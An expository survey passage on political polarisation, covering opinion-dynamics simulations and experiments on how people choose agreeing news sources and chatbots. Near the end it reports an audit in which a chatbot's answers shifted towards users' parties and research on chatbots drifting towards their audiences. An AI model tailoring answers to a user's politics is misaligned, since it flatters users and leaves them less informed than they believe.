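Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024), in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*, let people select their news but not their contacts. Influence in their network can run one way, so a person may listen to someone who doesn't listen back. Each person also has a fixed inner leaning, which determines the news she sees. Opinions run from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, a person's next opinion gives weight $d$ to the news and weight $c = 1 - d$ to her contacts. In the long run, a group's average opinion is

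$$d \times (\text{average of the group's own news}) + c \times (\text{average of all news})$$

In one example, the news people see averages 0.78 for those who lean right and −0.78 for those who lean left. If news has about 47 per cent of the weight in their opinions, the two groups' opinions average 0.37 and −0.37. The average of all news is zero, so contact with a mixed network leaves the gap between the groups' opinions at about half the gap between their news. If everyone saw news from both sides at random and gave it little weight, the whole population would settle close to neutral.

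Fraiman and colleagues' groups hold less extreme opinions than the news they read, so it matters where the outlets' positions come from. Suppose supporters of the wage bill average 0.6 and opponents 0.4, and each group reads only its own outlet. If each outlet prints its readers' average opinion, reading it gives neither group a reason to become more extreme. But if the outlets stay at 0.9 and 0.1, and readers move a tenth of the way towards them each week, the groups reach 0.63 and 0.37 after one week and eventually approach 0.9 and 0.1. Selection and averaging are then enough to polarise readers, because the outlets remain more extreme than they are.

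Outlets might take such positions to make more money. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant beyond their most extreme readers so that they can charge more. But an outlet can only pull readers towards its position if they are open to views that far from their own. With bounded confidence and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, supporters at 0.6 would ignore an outlet at 0.9 and would not move. Very picky readers can therefore be harder to polarise than tolerant ones. Outlets that adapt to their readers raise a different problem, which a later section covers using a simulation of AI models that learn from their audiences.

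Most models in this section fix how strongly people prefer similar views, but in a reinforcing spiral that preference grows as views become stronger. In *Dynamic Spirals Put to Test*, Song and Boomgaarden (2017) simulated such a spiral between partisan news and political attitudes. Their model also included the people voters talk to and the timing of elections. According to Waldherr and Wettstein's (2019) summary in *Bridging the Gaps*, the same kind of media use could stabilise attitudes or polarise them, depending on whom voters talked to and other circumstances.

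A calculation shows how conversation could stop a spiral. Suppose partisan news increases a voter's distance from neutral by 10 per cent each month, and talking to colleagues from the other party then reduces it by 4 per cent. Her distance from neutral nearly doubles in a year. If the conversations reduce it by 12 per cent instead, it shrinks by about a third. She reads the same news in both cases, so a study that measured only her reading would miss the difference.

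### Repulsion, noise and measurement

In the simulations so far, people who hear an opposing view move towards it or ignore it. *Understanding Dynamics of Polarization via Multiagent Social Simulation*, by Haque, Ajmeri and Singh, also lets them move away from it. A person moves towards a view close to her own, ignores one at a middling distance and moves away from one further away than a second threshold. Views run from −1 to 1. Suppose a voter at 0.2 hears a view of −0.6, which is 0.8 away, and her threshold for rejection is 0.7. If each meeting moves her by a tenth of the distance, she moves to 0.28.

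Baumann and colleagues cite earlier models in which repulsion combined with a preference for similar people lowers polarisation, as one might expect, since people who avoid their opponents can't be repelled by them. But Haque and colleagues find that more selective exposure increases polarisation. Their simulated users also respond to likes and dislikes and decide which posts to pass on, so repulsion is only one of several differences between the models. Whether selection raises or lowers polarisation can therefore depend on details that have little to do with selection.

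Experiments are needed to find out whether people really move away from opposing views. *Polarization on Social Media* (2024) tests whether online content draws users' opinions closer to it or drives them away, and simulates what each response would mean for a whole population. This is a good use of simulation because it starts from a response that researchers can measure.

Random influences on opinion (noise) can also change the result. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Paradox of Information Access*, assume that people read only content close to their own views and that, within this range, more extreme content has more influence, up to a point. In their model, the population splits in two. The split sharpens as the amount of content grows, but weakens when people receive more random influence from outside their usual range. Such noise could include a chance conversation at work or an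 unusual news event, so simulations that omit it may exaggerate how firmly people stay in their groups.

Finally, the answer can depend on how researchers measure polarisation. Sîrbu and colleagues count clusters, adjusting for their size, so two equal clusters count as 2 whether they lie at 0.45 and 0.55 or at 0 and 1. Dandekar and colleagues add up the squared differences in opinion between people who are in contact. They acknowledge that this figure is low when two hostile camps hardly talk to each other, though many people would call such a society polarised.

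Even their result about averaging depends partly on this choice. Suppose one of five people fully supports the wage bill and never changes her mind, while the other four fully oppose it. Two of the four listen only to her and adopt her opinion. The other two hardly listen to anyone. Among people in regular contact, the sum of squared differences in opinion falls from 2 to 0. Across all ten possible pairs, it rises from 4 to 6, because the split has changed from one against four to three against two. Still, nobody has moved beyond the initial range of opinions, and averaging would normally lead to agreement eventually if everyone were open to some influence.

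In Fraiman and colleagues' example, everyone starts with an opinion of either −1 or 1, regardless of their inner leaning. The right-leaning and left-leaning groups both average about zero at first, and the gap between their averages then grows to 0.74. Yet the variance of opinions across the whole population falls from 1 to about 0.15, because nearly everyone has become more moderate. Whether polarisation rises or falls in this example therefore depends on whether it is measured by the gap between the groups or by the overall spread.

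### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome, but not that real voters satisfy those assumptions. Biased interpretation, mutual reinforcement and extreme outlets can each produce two opposing camps when people also select views similar to their own, so we can't tell from finding two such camps in a survey which of these produced them. The proofs about averaging are more useful for ruling out explanations. If opinions in a closed group become more extreme than any its members held at the start, averaging among them can't be the whole explanation.

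Researchers can narrow the possibilities by building measured behaviour into a model and comparing its results with data. Waldherr and Wettstein suggest taking a model that fits one dataset and testing it on another, because a modeller who keeps adjusting the rules can fit a single case too closely. Lee and Xu got substantially different results from political scientist Robert Axelrod's classic model of how culture spreads when they put in estimates of the size and variety of people's real social networks.

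Comparing simulations with data can also reveal a missing assumption. *Effect of Network Homophily and Partisanship on Social Media* models how topics that aren't political in themselves come to divide people by party. Earlier simulations had produced this division only among intense partisans, while empirical studies found it among moderates too. The new model therefore adds a tendency for people to form ties with others like themselves. Even if it matches the data better, a different addition, such as more partisan news, might match them equally well. To choose between the two, researchers would need to know whom moderates talk to and what they read.

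## Laboratory experiments on choosing between agreeing and disagreeing material

The simulations assume that people prefer views similar to their own and vary the strength of that preference. Laboratory experiments measure this preference by letting people choose what to read from a list the experimenter controls.

In a typical experiment, participants first state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a shop should renew its manager's contract. They then see a list of titles or short summaries, usually half of which support their side. In *Refugees in the media*, for example, participants saw four newspaper headlines in random order. Two were for articles friendly to refugees, such as a forecast that migrants would help the economy, and two were for hostile articles, such as a warning about ISIS fighters among the refugees. After each headline, participants could read the article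 or skip to the next headline. Researchers then compare how many like-minded and opposing items participants chose. Some researchers instead ask participants to rate how much they want each item, or measure how long they spend reading it.

### Doubt in the 1960s and revival in the 1980s

Early results seemed to support Festinger's theory. In a 1961 experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, mothers said whether a child's development depended mainly on genes or on environment, and could then hear a speech for either view. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them. But Freedman and Sears's 1965 review of 14 research reports cast doubt on a general preference for agreement. Some of the conflicting results came from their own experiments. In one, people who had decided to convict a defendant strongly preferred new arguments for acquitting him.

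Two reviews in the mid-1980s, by the psychologists Cotton and Frey, covered about twice as many reports and were more favourable to Festinger. They argued that people prefer material they agree with under some conditions, especially when they are committed to a view, and that experimenters had to control for other reasons to choose an article, such as its novelty or its usefulness for a coming task. If only the opposing article offers new arguments, a participant may pick it even though she would rather read something she agrees with. However, Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015), in *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility*, list Cotton among the reviewers who found the evidence insufficient, so the revival of Festinger's idea was not clear-cut.

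### The average preference

Hart and colleagues followed these verbal reviews with a meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from many studies. It covered 67 reports containing 91 studies, with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. They measured each group's preference as $d$, the difference between its interest in like-minded and opposing material, in standard deviations. The average was 0.36 in favour of like-minded material, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.39.

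To see what this means for a choice between one like-minded and one opposing article, we can use the conversion that Hart and colleagues used:

$$\text{odds of a like-minded choice} = e^{1.81d}$$

An effect size of $d = 0.36$ corresponds to odds of 1.92 to 1, so people would pick the like-minded article about 66 times in 100. For political topics, $d$ was 0.46, which corresponds to about 70 times in 100. Co-author Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people would seek out the other side about one time in three.

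A preference of this size, which multiplies the odds of choosing an agreeable article by 1.92, may affect what a person reads less than their surroundings do. With a balanced set of articles, it would raise the agreeable share of our voter's reading from 50 to 66 per cent. If eight of the ten articles her friends share favour the wage bill, as in the earlier example, the share would be 80 per cent without any preference and 88 per cent with it.

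Results also varied widely around the average. One group of smokers had a $d$ of 3.32, while a group in another study had −1.50, a strong preference for opposing material. The average $d$ was 0.41 when people chose what to receive and 0.26 when they rated their interest. Hart and colleagues found no sign that journals had inflated the average by rejecting weak results, and the few dissertations and theses in the sample had a higher average than the journal articles.

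### When people choose the other side

Some studies varied a factor that might strengthen or weaken the preference. The table gives Hart and colleagues' averages for those studies, with each $d$ converted into choices by the formula above.

| Factor | Level | $d$ | Like-minded choices in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to one's view | High | 0.43 | 69 |
| | Low | 0.15 | 57 |
| Confidence | High | 0.19 | 59 |
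| | Low | 0.53 | 72 |
| Link to personal values | Strong | 0.80 | 81 |
| | Weak | 0.33 | 65 |
| Quality of like-minded material | High | 0.55 | 73 |
| | Low | −0.01 | 50 |
| More useful for a coming task | Like-minded material | 0.54 | 73 |
| | Both equally | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Opposing material | −0.39 | 33 |

Some of these averages rest on very few groups, including six for each level of personal values and eight for each level of quality.

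The result for commitment is what dissonance theory predicts. People counted as highly committed if, for example, they had defended their view to others or put a lot of effort into it, much as our voter does when she puts up her garden sign. Other results fit the theory less well. Challenging people's views just before they chose had no clear effect, although the theory predicts that it would make them want more support. Nor did people prefer agreeing material more strongly after decisions they could no longer change.

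Confidence weakened the preference for agreeing material, whereas commitment strengthened it. The result for confidence contradicts Che and Mierendorff's model of attention, in which readers who are surer of their view choose like-minded outlets and less sure readers look at the other side. But Hart and colleagues' measure of confidence covers more than how likely people thought they were to be right. Some experimenters raised confidence by falsely telling participants that they were good at forming accurate opinions, and people who trust their own judgement have less reason to fear that a bad argument will fool them.

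In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, the quality of material depended on the expertise of its source. Participants preferred their own side's material when it came from experts, but leaned towards the other side's when it came from novices. Hart and colleagues interpret this as self-defence, since a weak opposing argument is no threat. They expected people who wanted accuracy to seek out strong opposing arguments. But the pattern also fits Dorst's model, in which people who want only the truth choose opposing material when its mistakes are easy to find.

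The preference for agreeing material reverses most clearly when opposing material is more useful. People who expect to debate an issue want to know what their opponents will say, while people who have to write an essay defending their view want material that supports it. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence of an accuracy motive, but someone who reads the other side to rebut it may not care whether it is right. It is encouraging that people will read opposing material when they have a use for it, but this is weak evidence that they want the truth.

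A more direct test of the accuracy motive is whether people become more even-handed when the outcome matters to them. In one experiment, only some participants could win a prize for a correct decision. Across the studies that varied what was at stake, the preference for agreement was 0.22 when the outcome mattered and 0.28 when it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This seems to count against the idea that people read their own side only because nothing depends on it. It doesn't count against the idea that they do so because they trust their own side more, since a prize gives people no reason to read a source they consider wrong.

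Hart and colleagues concluded that defending one's views matters more than accuracy, partly because the factors they linked to defence explained 13 per cent of the variation between groups, while those linked to accuracy explained another 7 per cent. The comparison is uneven because they had seven factors for defence and only two for accuracy. If low-quality material can attract a truth-seeker to read the other side, as in Dorst's model, one of the seven defence factors may also be linked to accuracy.

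### Choosing arguments by their source

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that many earlier experiments had used material too dull to provoke a reaction, so they used real arguments about gun control and affirmative action from interest groups and party platforms. Participants were students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in the first experiment and 136 in the second.

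Each student saw a computer display with 16 hidden arguments on one of the two issues. Labels showed which organisation had made each argument, and Taber and Lodge told the students where each organisation stood. The students could open eight arguments, with no time limit. Taber and Lodge asked them to be even-handed, so that they could explain the issue to other students afterwards.

Despite that instruction, the third of students who knew most about politics took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from like-minded groups. The typical knowledgeable opponent of gun control opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Students who knew little about politics were much less selective. Knowledgeable students may have cared more about defending their side, or they may have had firmer opinions about which organisations to believe.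 We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

Taber and Lodge also measured opinions before and after this task. Among the most knowledgeable third, two students who started 30 points apart on a 100-point scale of support for affirmative action would typically have ended about 40 points apart. The views of students who searched most one-sidedly also became more extreme, while those of the least one-sided did not. But Taber and Lodge did not randomly assign students to read one side, so strong feelings may have made some of them both more selective and more likely to harden their views, whatever they read.

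Every student opened eight arguments, so choosing one more from their own side meant choosing one fewer from the other. In Garrett's study, partisan news readers could choose as many stories as they liked. The odds that a reader would choose a story rose by about 28 per cent with each extra point of expected support, on his scale from 2 to 10, but fell by only about 6 per cent with each extra point of expected challenge. The two studies suggest that requiring a fixed number of choices can make people look keener to avoid opposing material than they are.

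Taber and Lodge's students, like Garrett's readers, spent longer on opposing material once they had opened it. In Garrett's data, each extra point of challenge that readers found in a story was associated with about 9 per cent more reading time, compared with 2 per cent for each extra point of support. He thought this might mean that readers want to keep up with other views. Taber and Lodge's second experiment suggests that they may instead be arguing against what they read. In a separate task, students read arguments from both sides and wrote down their thoughts. They had more thoughts about the opposing arguments, and nearly all of these were attacks. Reading time is therefore a poor measure of selective exposure, because a long time spent on an opposing article may reflect interest or hostility.

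### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) tested whether people would give up the chance of a larger prize to avoid reading opposing views. In September 2015 they recruited 202 Americans online and asked whether same-sex marriage should be legal. Each participant could read eight statements against their own view and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements they agreed with and enter a draw for $7. Sixty-three per cent chose the statements they agreed with, as did 62 per cent of the 245 people in a repeat of the experiment.

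That is striking, but participants gave up very little. Assuming one of the 202 participants won, giving up $3 of the prize cost each person about 1.5 cents on average. The experiment also had no comparison group choosing between two neutral texts, so we don't know how many people took the $7 option for other reasons, such as not paying attention to the prizes. Because each participant had to read one side or the other, the experiment can't distinguish between avoiding opposing statements and seeking out ones they agreed with.

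Frimer and colleagues mainly asked whether the left and the right differ. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage and 61 per cent of opponents took the smaller prize. In further studies, they asked people how interested they were in hearing from each side about elections, abortion, gun control and other disputes. Across all their data, from 2,417 people, the preference for one's own side was 0.63 for liberals and 0.58 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

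Frimer and colleagues list four earlier studies in which conservatives were more selective, several that found no clear difference, and one of Facebook users in which liberals were more selective. They think the results differ partly because one side's material was easier to find in some studies. Their best example is the 1940 campaign. Republicans in Erie County seemed more one-sided than Democrats, but the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much on its campaign. After allowing for this, Sears and Freedman (1967) concluded that the Democrats had been more selective.

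People in the later studies also expected that listening to the other side would take effort, frustrate them and harm their relationship with the speaker. Frimer and colleagues found that already knowing the other side's views didn't explain people's lack of interest in hearing them. This is some evidence that people find disagreement unpleasant, though the evidence relies on their predictions of how they would feel.

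### Recommendations beside the outlet's name

Most of these experiments tell people little about an item except which side it is on, but websites often also show how popular a story is. In *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media*, Messing and Westwood (2012) tested whether popularity affects which stories people choose. They recruited 739 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants chose one of four stories in each of four categories: world news, business, sport and entertainment. Messing and Westwood randomly labelled the stories as coming from Fox News, MSNBC, USA Today or Reuters. Some participants saw only these labels, some saw only the number of recommendations for each story, and some saw both. In each set of four, one story had over 10,000 recommendations and the others had fewer than 1,000.

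When Republicans saw only labels, they chose the Fox story 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had picked at random. When they also saw recommendations, the figure fell to 25 per cent. The share of Democrats choosing MSNBC fell only from 30 to 27 per cent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Partisans who saw both labels and recommendations chose heavily recommended stories from the opposing outlet at more than twice the rate expected by chance.

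Half the categories in this experiment were sport and entertainment, where a partisan outlet offers little to agree or disagree with, so recommendations could outweigh the outlet's label fairly easily. The recommendations were anonymous totals, so the experiment doesn't show that friends' endorsements outweigh the label. In a second experiment, 141 students browsed 80 stories, and Messing and Westwood attached recommendations to some of them at random. Students opened 14.1 per cent of the recommended stories and 12.9 per cent of the others. But they showed no detectable preference for like-minded outlets, so the experiment couldn't test whether recommendations overcome partisan selection.

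Awobamise and Jarrar (2019), in *Social Media Endorsement and Selective Exposure*, found that endorsements again reduced partisan selection in Nigeria. However, Arceneaux and colleagues (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, found that signs of popularity did not make tweets more credible to teenagers or adults, or change their opinions on policy. Popularity may therefore lead partisans to open a story from an opposing outlet without making them more likely to believe it.

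### What the menus leave out

At home, our voter could ignore the articles about the wage bill and watch a film. Suppose 60 people in 100 would do that, and the other 40 would choose like-minded articles 66 per cent of the time. An experiment that makes all 100 choose an article might produce 66 like-minded choices, even though only about 26 people would have read a like-minded article at home. The people who prefer films may also care less about politics, so those who read the news could be more selective than the laboratory average.

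University students made up 84 per cent of the groups in Hart and colleagues' analysis, and their average preference was 0.35. The average was 0.66 in the 13 groups that were mixed or made up of neither university nor high school students. Thirteen groups are too few to be conclusive, but the difference suggests that student samples may understate how selective other adults are.

Many experiments also offer no balanced source. If our voter must choose between a newspaper that supports the bill and one that opposes it, she may pick the first even though she would have preferred a neutral report. Metzger and colleagues cite credibility research as a reason to expect this, since people often rate balanced sources as more believable than one-sided ones.

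People may choose information for reasons other than agreement. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports an experiment in which people who faced a threat to their health chose reassuring information. The researchers tentatively suggest that the wish for reassurance may outweigh the wish to defend one's own opinion. For example, someone who believes a treatment is dangerous, but is told that she needs it, might prefer an article saying that it is safe.

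Even when people clearly choose material they agree with, the choice alone doesn't show why they made it. Metzger and colleagues note that earlier researchers attributed selective exposure to cognitive dissonance without measuring whether opposing news made people uncomfortable.

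## Experiments that separate liking agreement from trusting it

Suppose our voter reads the newspaper that favours the wage bill because she enjoys agreement, while a friend reads it because he trusts it more. An ordinary experiment in which people choose from a list of headlines can't separate these motives, because both readers make the same choices.

Besides paying for correct answers, an experimenter can change what people believe about a source. If readers learned that their newspaper had left out half of an official report, those who read it because they trusted it would trust it less and might stop reading it. Those who read it because they liked hearing their own views might not mind, as long as the missing half was unwelcome to them.

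### One newspaper, two ways of reporting

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) changed what people believed about the slant of a real newspaper. They told American voters about a 2021 bill for a $15 minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan office that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which supported the Democrats' position, and to eliminate 1.4 million jobs, which supported the Republicans' position.

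The Boston Herald had published two articles on the bill. The first mentioned only the lost jobs, and the second, four days later, gave both figures. Chopra and colleagues told a random half of the participants what the first article had reported, and told the rest what the second had. Everyone knew the same facts about the bill, and everything they heard about the Herald was true. The researchers then offered them a month of a free weekly newsletter containing the Herald's top three articles on economic policy, and recorded who signed up.

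A second experiment reversed the slant. The office had estimated that a Republican health care plan would leave over 20 million more people uninsured and reduce the deficit by over $100 billion. The Herald had reported only the uninsured figure for the Senate's version of the plan, but both figures for the House's version.

The choice of newspaper mattered because one true fact about the Herald's reporting could change participants' opinion of a paper they were unlikely to know well. Only 3 per cent had read it in the previous year. In a separate survey, 44 per cent of people were unsure which way it leaned, compared with 8 per cent for Fox News.

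If readers care only about accuracy, leaving out a figure should reduce sign-ups in both camps, whichever side the omission helps. If they care only about agreement, slant towards their own side should increase sign-ups. If they care about both, slant against their side should reduce sign-ups, while slant towards it could increase or reduce them. The two main experiments had about 5,000 participants, all of whom had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020, and follow-up studies brought the total to over 7,000. The table compares people who heard about the slanted article with people who heard about the balanced one.

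| Voters | Slant | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups if balanced | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Against their side | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Towards their side | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump | Against their side | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Towards their side | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

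Sign-ups for the Herald fell by nearly half among Biden voters and by over a quarter among Trump voters when it was slanted against their side. Slant towards their side had no significant effect in either group, so neither motive alone seems to explain the results.

The best evidence for a confirmation motive comes from the Biden voters. Both kinds of slant made them think the newsletter much less accurate. If sign-ups had fallen in proportion to perceived accuracy, friendly slant would have reduced them by about 6.9 points, but it reduced them by only 2.6. Biden voters minded the Herald's omissions much less when those omissions helped their side.

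The results for Trump voters are less conclusive. They hardly thought the newsletter less accurate when the Herald left out the poverty figure, so accuracy alone would predict a drop of only about 1.6 points. The observed change, a rise of 0.5 points, is too imprecise to rule that out. These voters may have trusted a right-leaning paper more, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation. Their 5.2-point drop in response to hostile slant is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics (p = 0.033) but not in a plain comparison of the two groups (p = 0.093).

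### How much each motive weighs

To compare the motives, Chopra and colleagues assumed that a person signs up if her utility from the newsletter is at least zero:

$$u = \bar u + \alpha s + \beta b + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is how accurate she thinks the newsletter is, and $b$ is how far she thinks it leans her way, both in standard deviations. The constant $\bar u$ is its basic appeal, and $\varepsilon$ covers her other tastes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much she cares about accuracy and agreement.

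Comparing people's ratings with their sign-ups would give misleading weights, because someone who likes the Herald for other reasons may also call it accurate. Chopra and colleagues therefore used only the differences in ratings that their random assignment produced. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.24 and $\beta$ at 0.35, so accuracy had 41 per cent of the total weight. That share is not significantly different from half.

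For Biden voters, the estimates are 0.20 for accuracy and 0.37 for agreement. Slant towards their views lowers the newsletter's utility by 0.15 because the newsletter seems less accurate, but raises it by 0.11 because they agree with it more, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Slant against their views lowers utility by 0.18 because the newsletter seems less accurate, and by another 0.32 because they disagree with it.

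But "about equal" is only a rough description, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy's share runs from about 19 to 63 per cent. For Trump voters alone it runs from about 5 to over 100 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. In an analysis by education that Chopra and colleagues hadn't planned, Biden voters without a college degree seemed to care almost entirely about agreement, while graduates gave the two motives similar weight.

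The two weights are also hard to compare because each is per standard deviation of a five-point survey rating, and a standard deviation of accuracy has no natural equivalent in slant. If people's ratings of accuracy had varied half as much, the same behaviour would have given accuracy half the weight. Chopra and colleagues got similar results with the raw ratings, but points on the two scales aren't naturally comparable either. The estimate shows that both motives affected sign-ups in this experiment, but not how much accuracy a reader would give up for a more agreeable slant.

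It is also unclear what $\beta$ measures, because it captures any reason to prefer friendly slant apart from perceived accuracy, not just enjoyment. In Suen's model of advisers, for example, a reader wants a like-minded source to pick out the facts that matter most for her decision. Chopra and colleagues tested this by asking another 388 people why the Herald had reported as it did. Of those who heard about a slanted article, 54 per cent mentioned political bias and only 2 per cent suggested that the paper was selecting what its readers needed. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that such answers reveal only the motives people are aware of.

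A Biden voter might also refuse a right-leaning newsletter in protest, because she doesn't want to add to its audience, even if she wouldn't mind reading it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people care about something besides accuracy than that they enjoy agreement.

People's explanations don't show whether they like agreement or trust it. Subscribers who knew about an omission were 63 per cent less likely to mention unbiased news as a reason for signing up than subscribers who had heard about balanced reporting. Chopra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen reasons that let them think well of themselves. But the people who cared most about fairness may also have declined the slanted newsletter, leaving subscribers who cared less.

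### Choosing agreement by mistake

People may choose like-minded sources even when agreement offers no enjoyment and they know exactly how reliable each source is. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018; published in a journal in 2021) tested this with coloured balls. Each of the 344 participants saw an urn of 20 green and orange balls and guessed the colour of one ball drawn at random. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned $10. Before guessing, participants chose one of two computerised advisers, knowing how often each would give each answer.

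Suppose 15 of the balls are green, so that someone who guesses green without advice is right 75 per cent of the time. In some rounds the advisers made false reports. The green-leaning adviser always reported green balls correctly but called 30 per cent of orange balls green, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. In other rounds the advisers never lied but left things out. The green-leaning adviser revealed 70 per cent of green balls and 30 per cent of orange ones, and otherwise said nothing. Again, the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. Someone who uses the advice as well as possible has these chances of guessing correctly:

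| | Green-leaning adviser | Orange-leaning adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers make false reports | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Advisers leave things out | 82.5% | 92.5% |

When advisers make false reports, the better adviser is the one who leans towards the more likely colour, because he can mislead only when the ball is orange, which is rare. When advisers leave things out, the other adviser is better. If the ball is orange, he usually reveals it, so when he says nothing there is an 87.5 per cent chance that the ball is green. Someone who always picks the adviser who leans towards the more likely colour will therefore make the right choice in the first kind of round but the wrong one in the second.

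Participants chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when advisers made false reports, but only 52 per cent of the time when advisers left things out. They chose correctly 89 per cent of the time when both advisers were biased the same way and one was plainly more informative, so confusion about the task doesn't fully explain their errors. Most participants followed a consistent rule. Those who always chose the adviser biased towards the more likely colour were as common as those who always chose correctly, and twice as common as those who always chose the adviser biased the other way.

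Liking agreement can't explain this, because participants had no attachment to either colour and the likelier colour kept changing. Trust can't explain it either, because they knew the advisers' error rates. When Charness and colleagues assigned the advisers, even people who usually chose badly guessed better with the better adviser, which shows they were able to use good advice. Participants often openly described their rule for choosing and thought it was a good strategy. Those who did worse on a reasoning test were more likely to follow a mistaken rule.

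Overall, participants' mistakes only slightly favoured agreement. They picked the adviser who leaned towards the likelier colour in 64 per cent of the rounds with false reports and 48 per cent of those with omissions. The average was 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for perfect choosers. Experiments with political articles found a much stronger preference for agreement, but the tasks are too different to use the gap as a measure of motivation.

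The same rule of thumb may also have affected the Herald experiments. A Biden voter might sign up for a left-leaning source's newsletter because she believes the source is the sensible choice for someone with her views, even if she doesn't expect to enjoy it. In their estimate, Chopra and colleagues would count her choice as a taste for agreement.

A similar experiment with 201 Americans varied the sources' reliability. When the two sources were equally reliable, about two-thirds of choices went to the one that leaned towards the likelier colour, which was the better choice. When the opposing source was wrong less often on the balls where it could mislead (30 per cent of the time instead of 70), about three-quarters of choices went to the opposing source. People chose it even when the urn was so lopsided that the less reliable source was more useful. So people with no stake in the answer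 will consult an opposing source if they know it is more reliable. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to win over distrustful readers, but readers can't easily make the same comparison because news outlets don't publish their error rates.

People can also get one-sided information through the questions they ask. Suppose our voter searches online for "minimum wage helps workers" and her neighbour searches for "minimum wage job losses". Both may want the truth and trust the search engine equally, but each is likely to get pages that match the wording of the search. A chatbot may also adjust to its user even if the user doesn't ask it to. In a preliminary audit of 160 people just before the 2026 American midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, towards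 the user's party when its memory of earlier conversations was on.

### Voters whom no outlet fully matches

Most voters in these studies clearly belong to one political side. In *What kind of bias do I want?*, da Silva (2026) studied voters who don't, such as left-conservatives, who want more redistribution but hold conservative views on culture, and right-progressives, who favour free-market economics but hold progressive views on culture. Most news outlets are left-progressive, right-conservative or somewhere in between, so these voters have to put up with some disagreement whichever of them they choose.

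When da Silva offered people a choice between two invented outlets, one left-progressive and one right-conservative, more than three-quarters of left-conservatives picked the right-conservative one. If they cared only about agreement, and equally about economics and culture, they would have had no reason to prefer either. He found a similar pattern in British survey data covering more than 53,000 people between 2014 and 2024. On a scale from 0 (an entirely left-progressive news diet) to 100 (entirely right-conservative), left-conservatives averaged 64 and right-progressives 57.

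Caring more about culture than economics could explain the left-conservatives' choices, but it would lead right-progressives to left-progressive outlets. The British figures may partly reflect which outlets are easiest to find, but that can't explain choices between two invented outlets. da Silva suggests that past support for right-wing parties leads people to right-wing news. If so, some of these voters are following a party loyalty that their views on the issues wouldn't predict. That loyalty could work through either motive, since people may both enjoy and trust their party's outlets more.

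Once they had an outlet, these voters chose stories selectively. Left-conservatives were much more likely to pick stories about culture in a right-conservative outlet than in a left-progressive one. Right-progressives paid more attention to economic stories in right-conservative outlets and to cultural stories in left-progressive ones. Someone who reads an outlet she half disagrees with may therefore still read mostly articles she agrees with, which researchers will miss if they record only the outlet.

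### Choosing between chatbots

AI chatbots allow a new test because people can compare their answers to the same questions. Heseltine and colleagues had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and then choose one system to use, with payment for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' names and others saw only neutral labels. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and uses them to study how chatbots might drift towards their audiences. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, from Anthropic. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accuracy.

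If people had chosen a chatbot for comfort while knowing that another was more accurate, payment should have narrowed the gap. The gap didn't close, which suggests that many participants believed they had chosen the more accurate chatbot. But we can't conclude that payment widened the gap, because the paid task came later, when participants had more experience with the chatbots. Some people may also value the pleasure of agreement more than a small payment.

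In 71 per cent of cases, participants returned to a system they had previously preferred. Figures from Törnberg and colleagues imply a rate of about 65 per cent without brand names and 77 per cent with them, so brand loyalty may add to repeat choices. But people also returned to systems whose names they didn't know, perhaps out of habit or because they liked the quality or the politics of the answers.

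People also choose fact-checking chatbots along political lines. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8 per cent of liberals picked a left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives picked a right-leaning one. But conservatives were more selective relative to moderates, 75.4 per cent of whom picked the left-leaning chatbot. Liberals chose it 13 percentage points more often than moderates did, and conservatives 40 points less often. Each chatbot could use only certain web sources, which affected its accuracy, so people might have preferred one for reasons other than politics.

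The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. These users may not be knowingly giving up accuracy for agreement, because they may not realise that they are learning less, and may even think that the agreeable chatbot is better informed.

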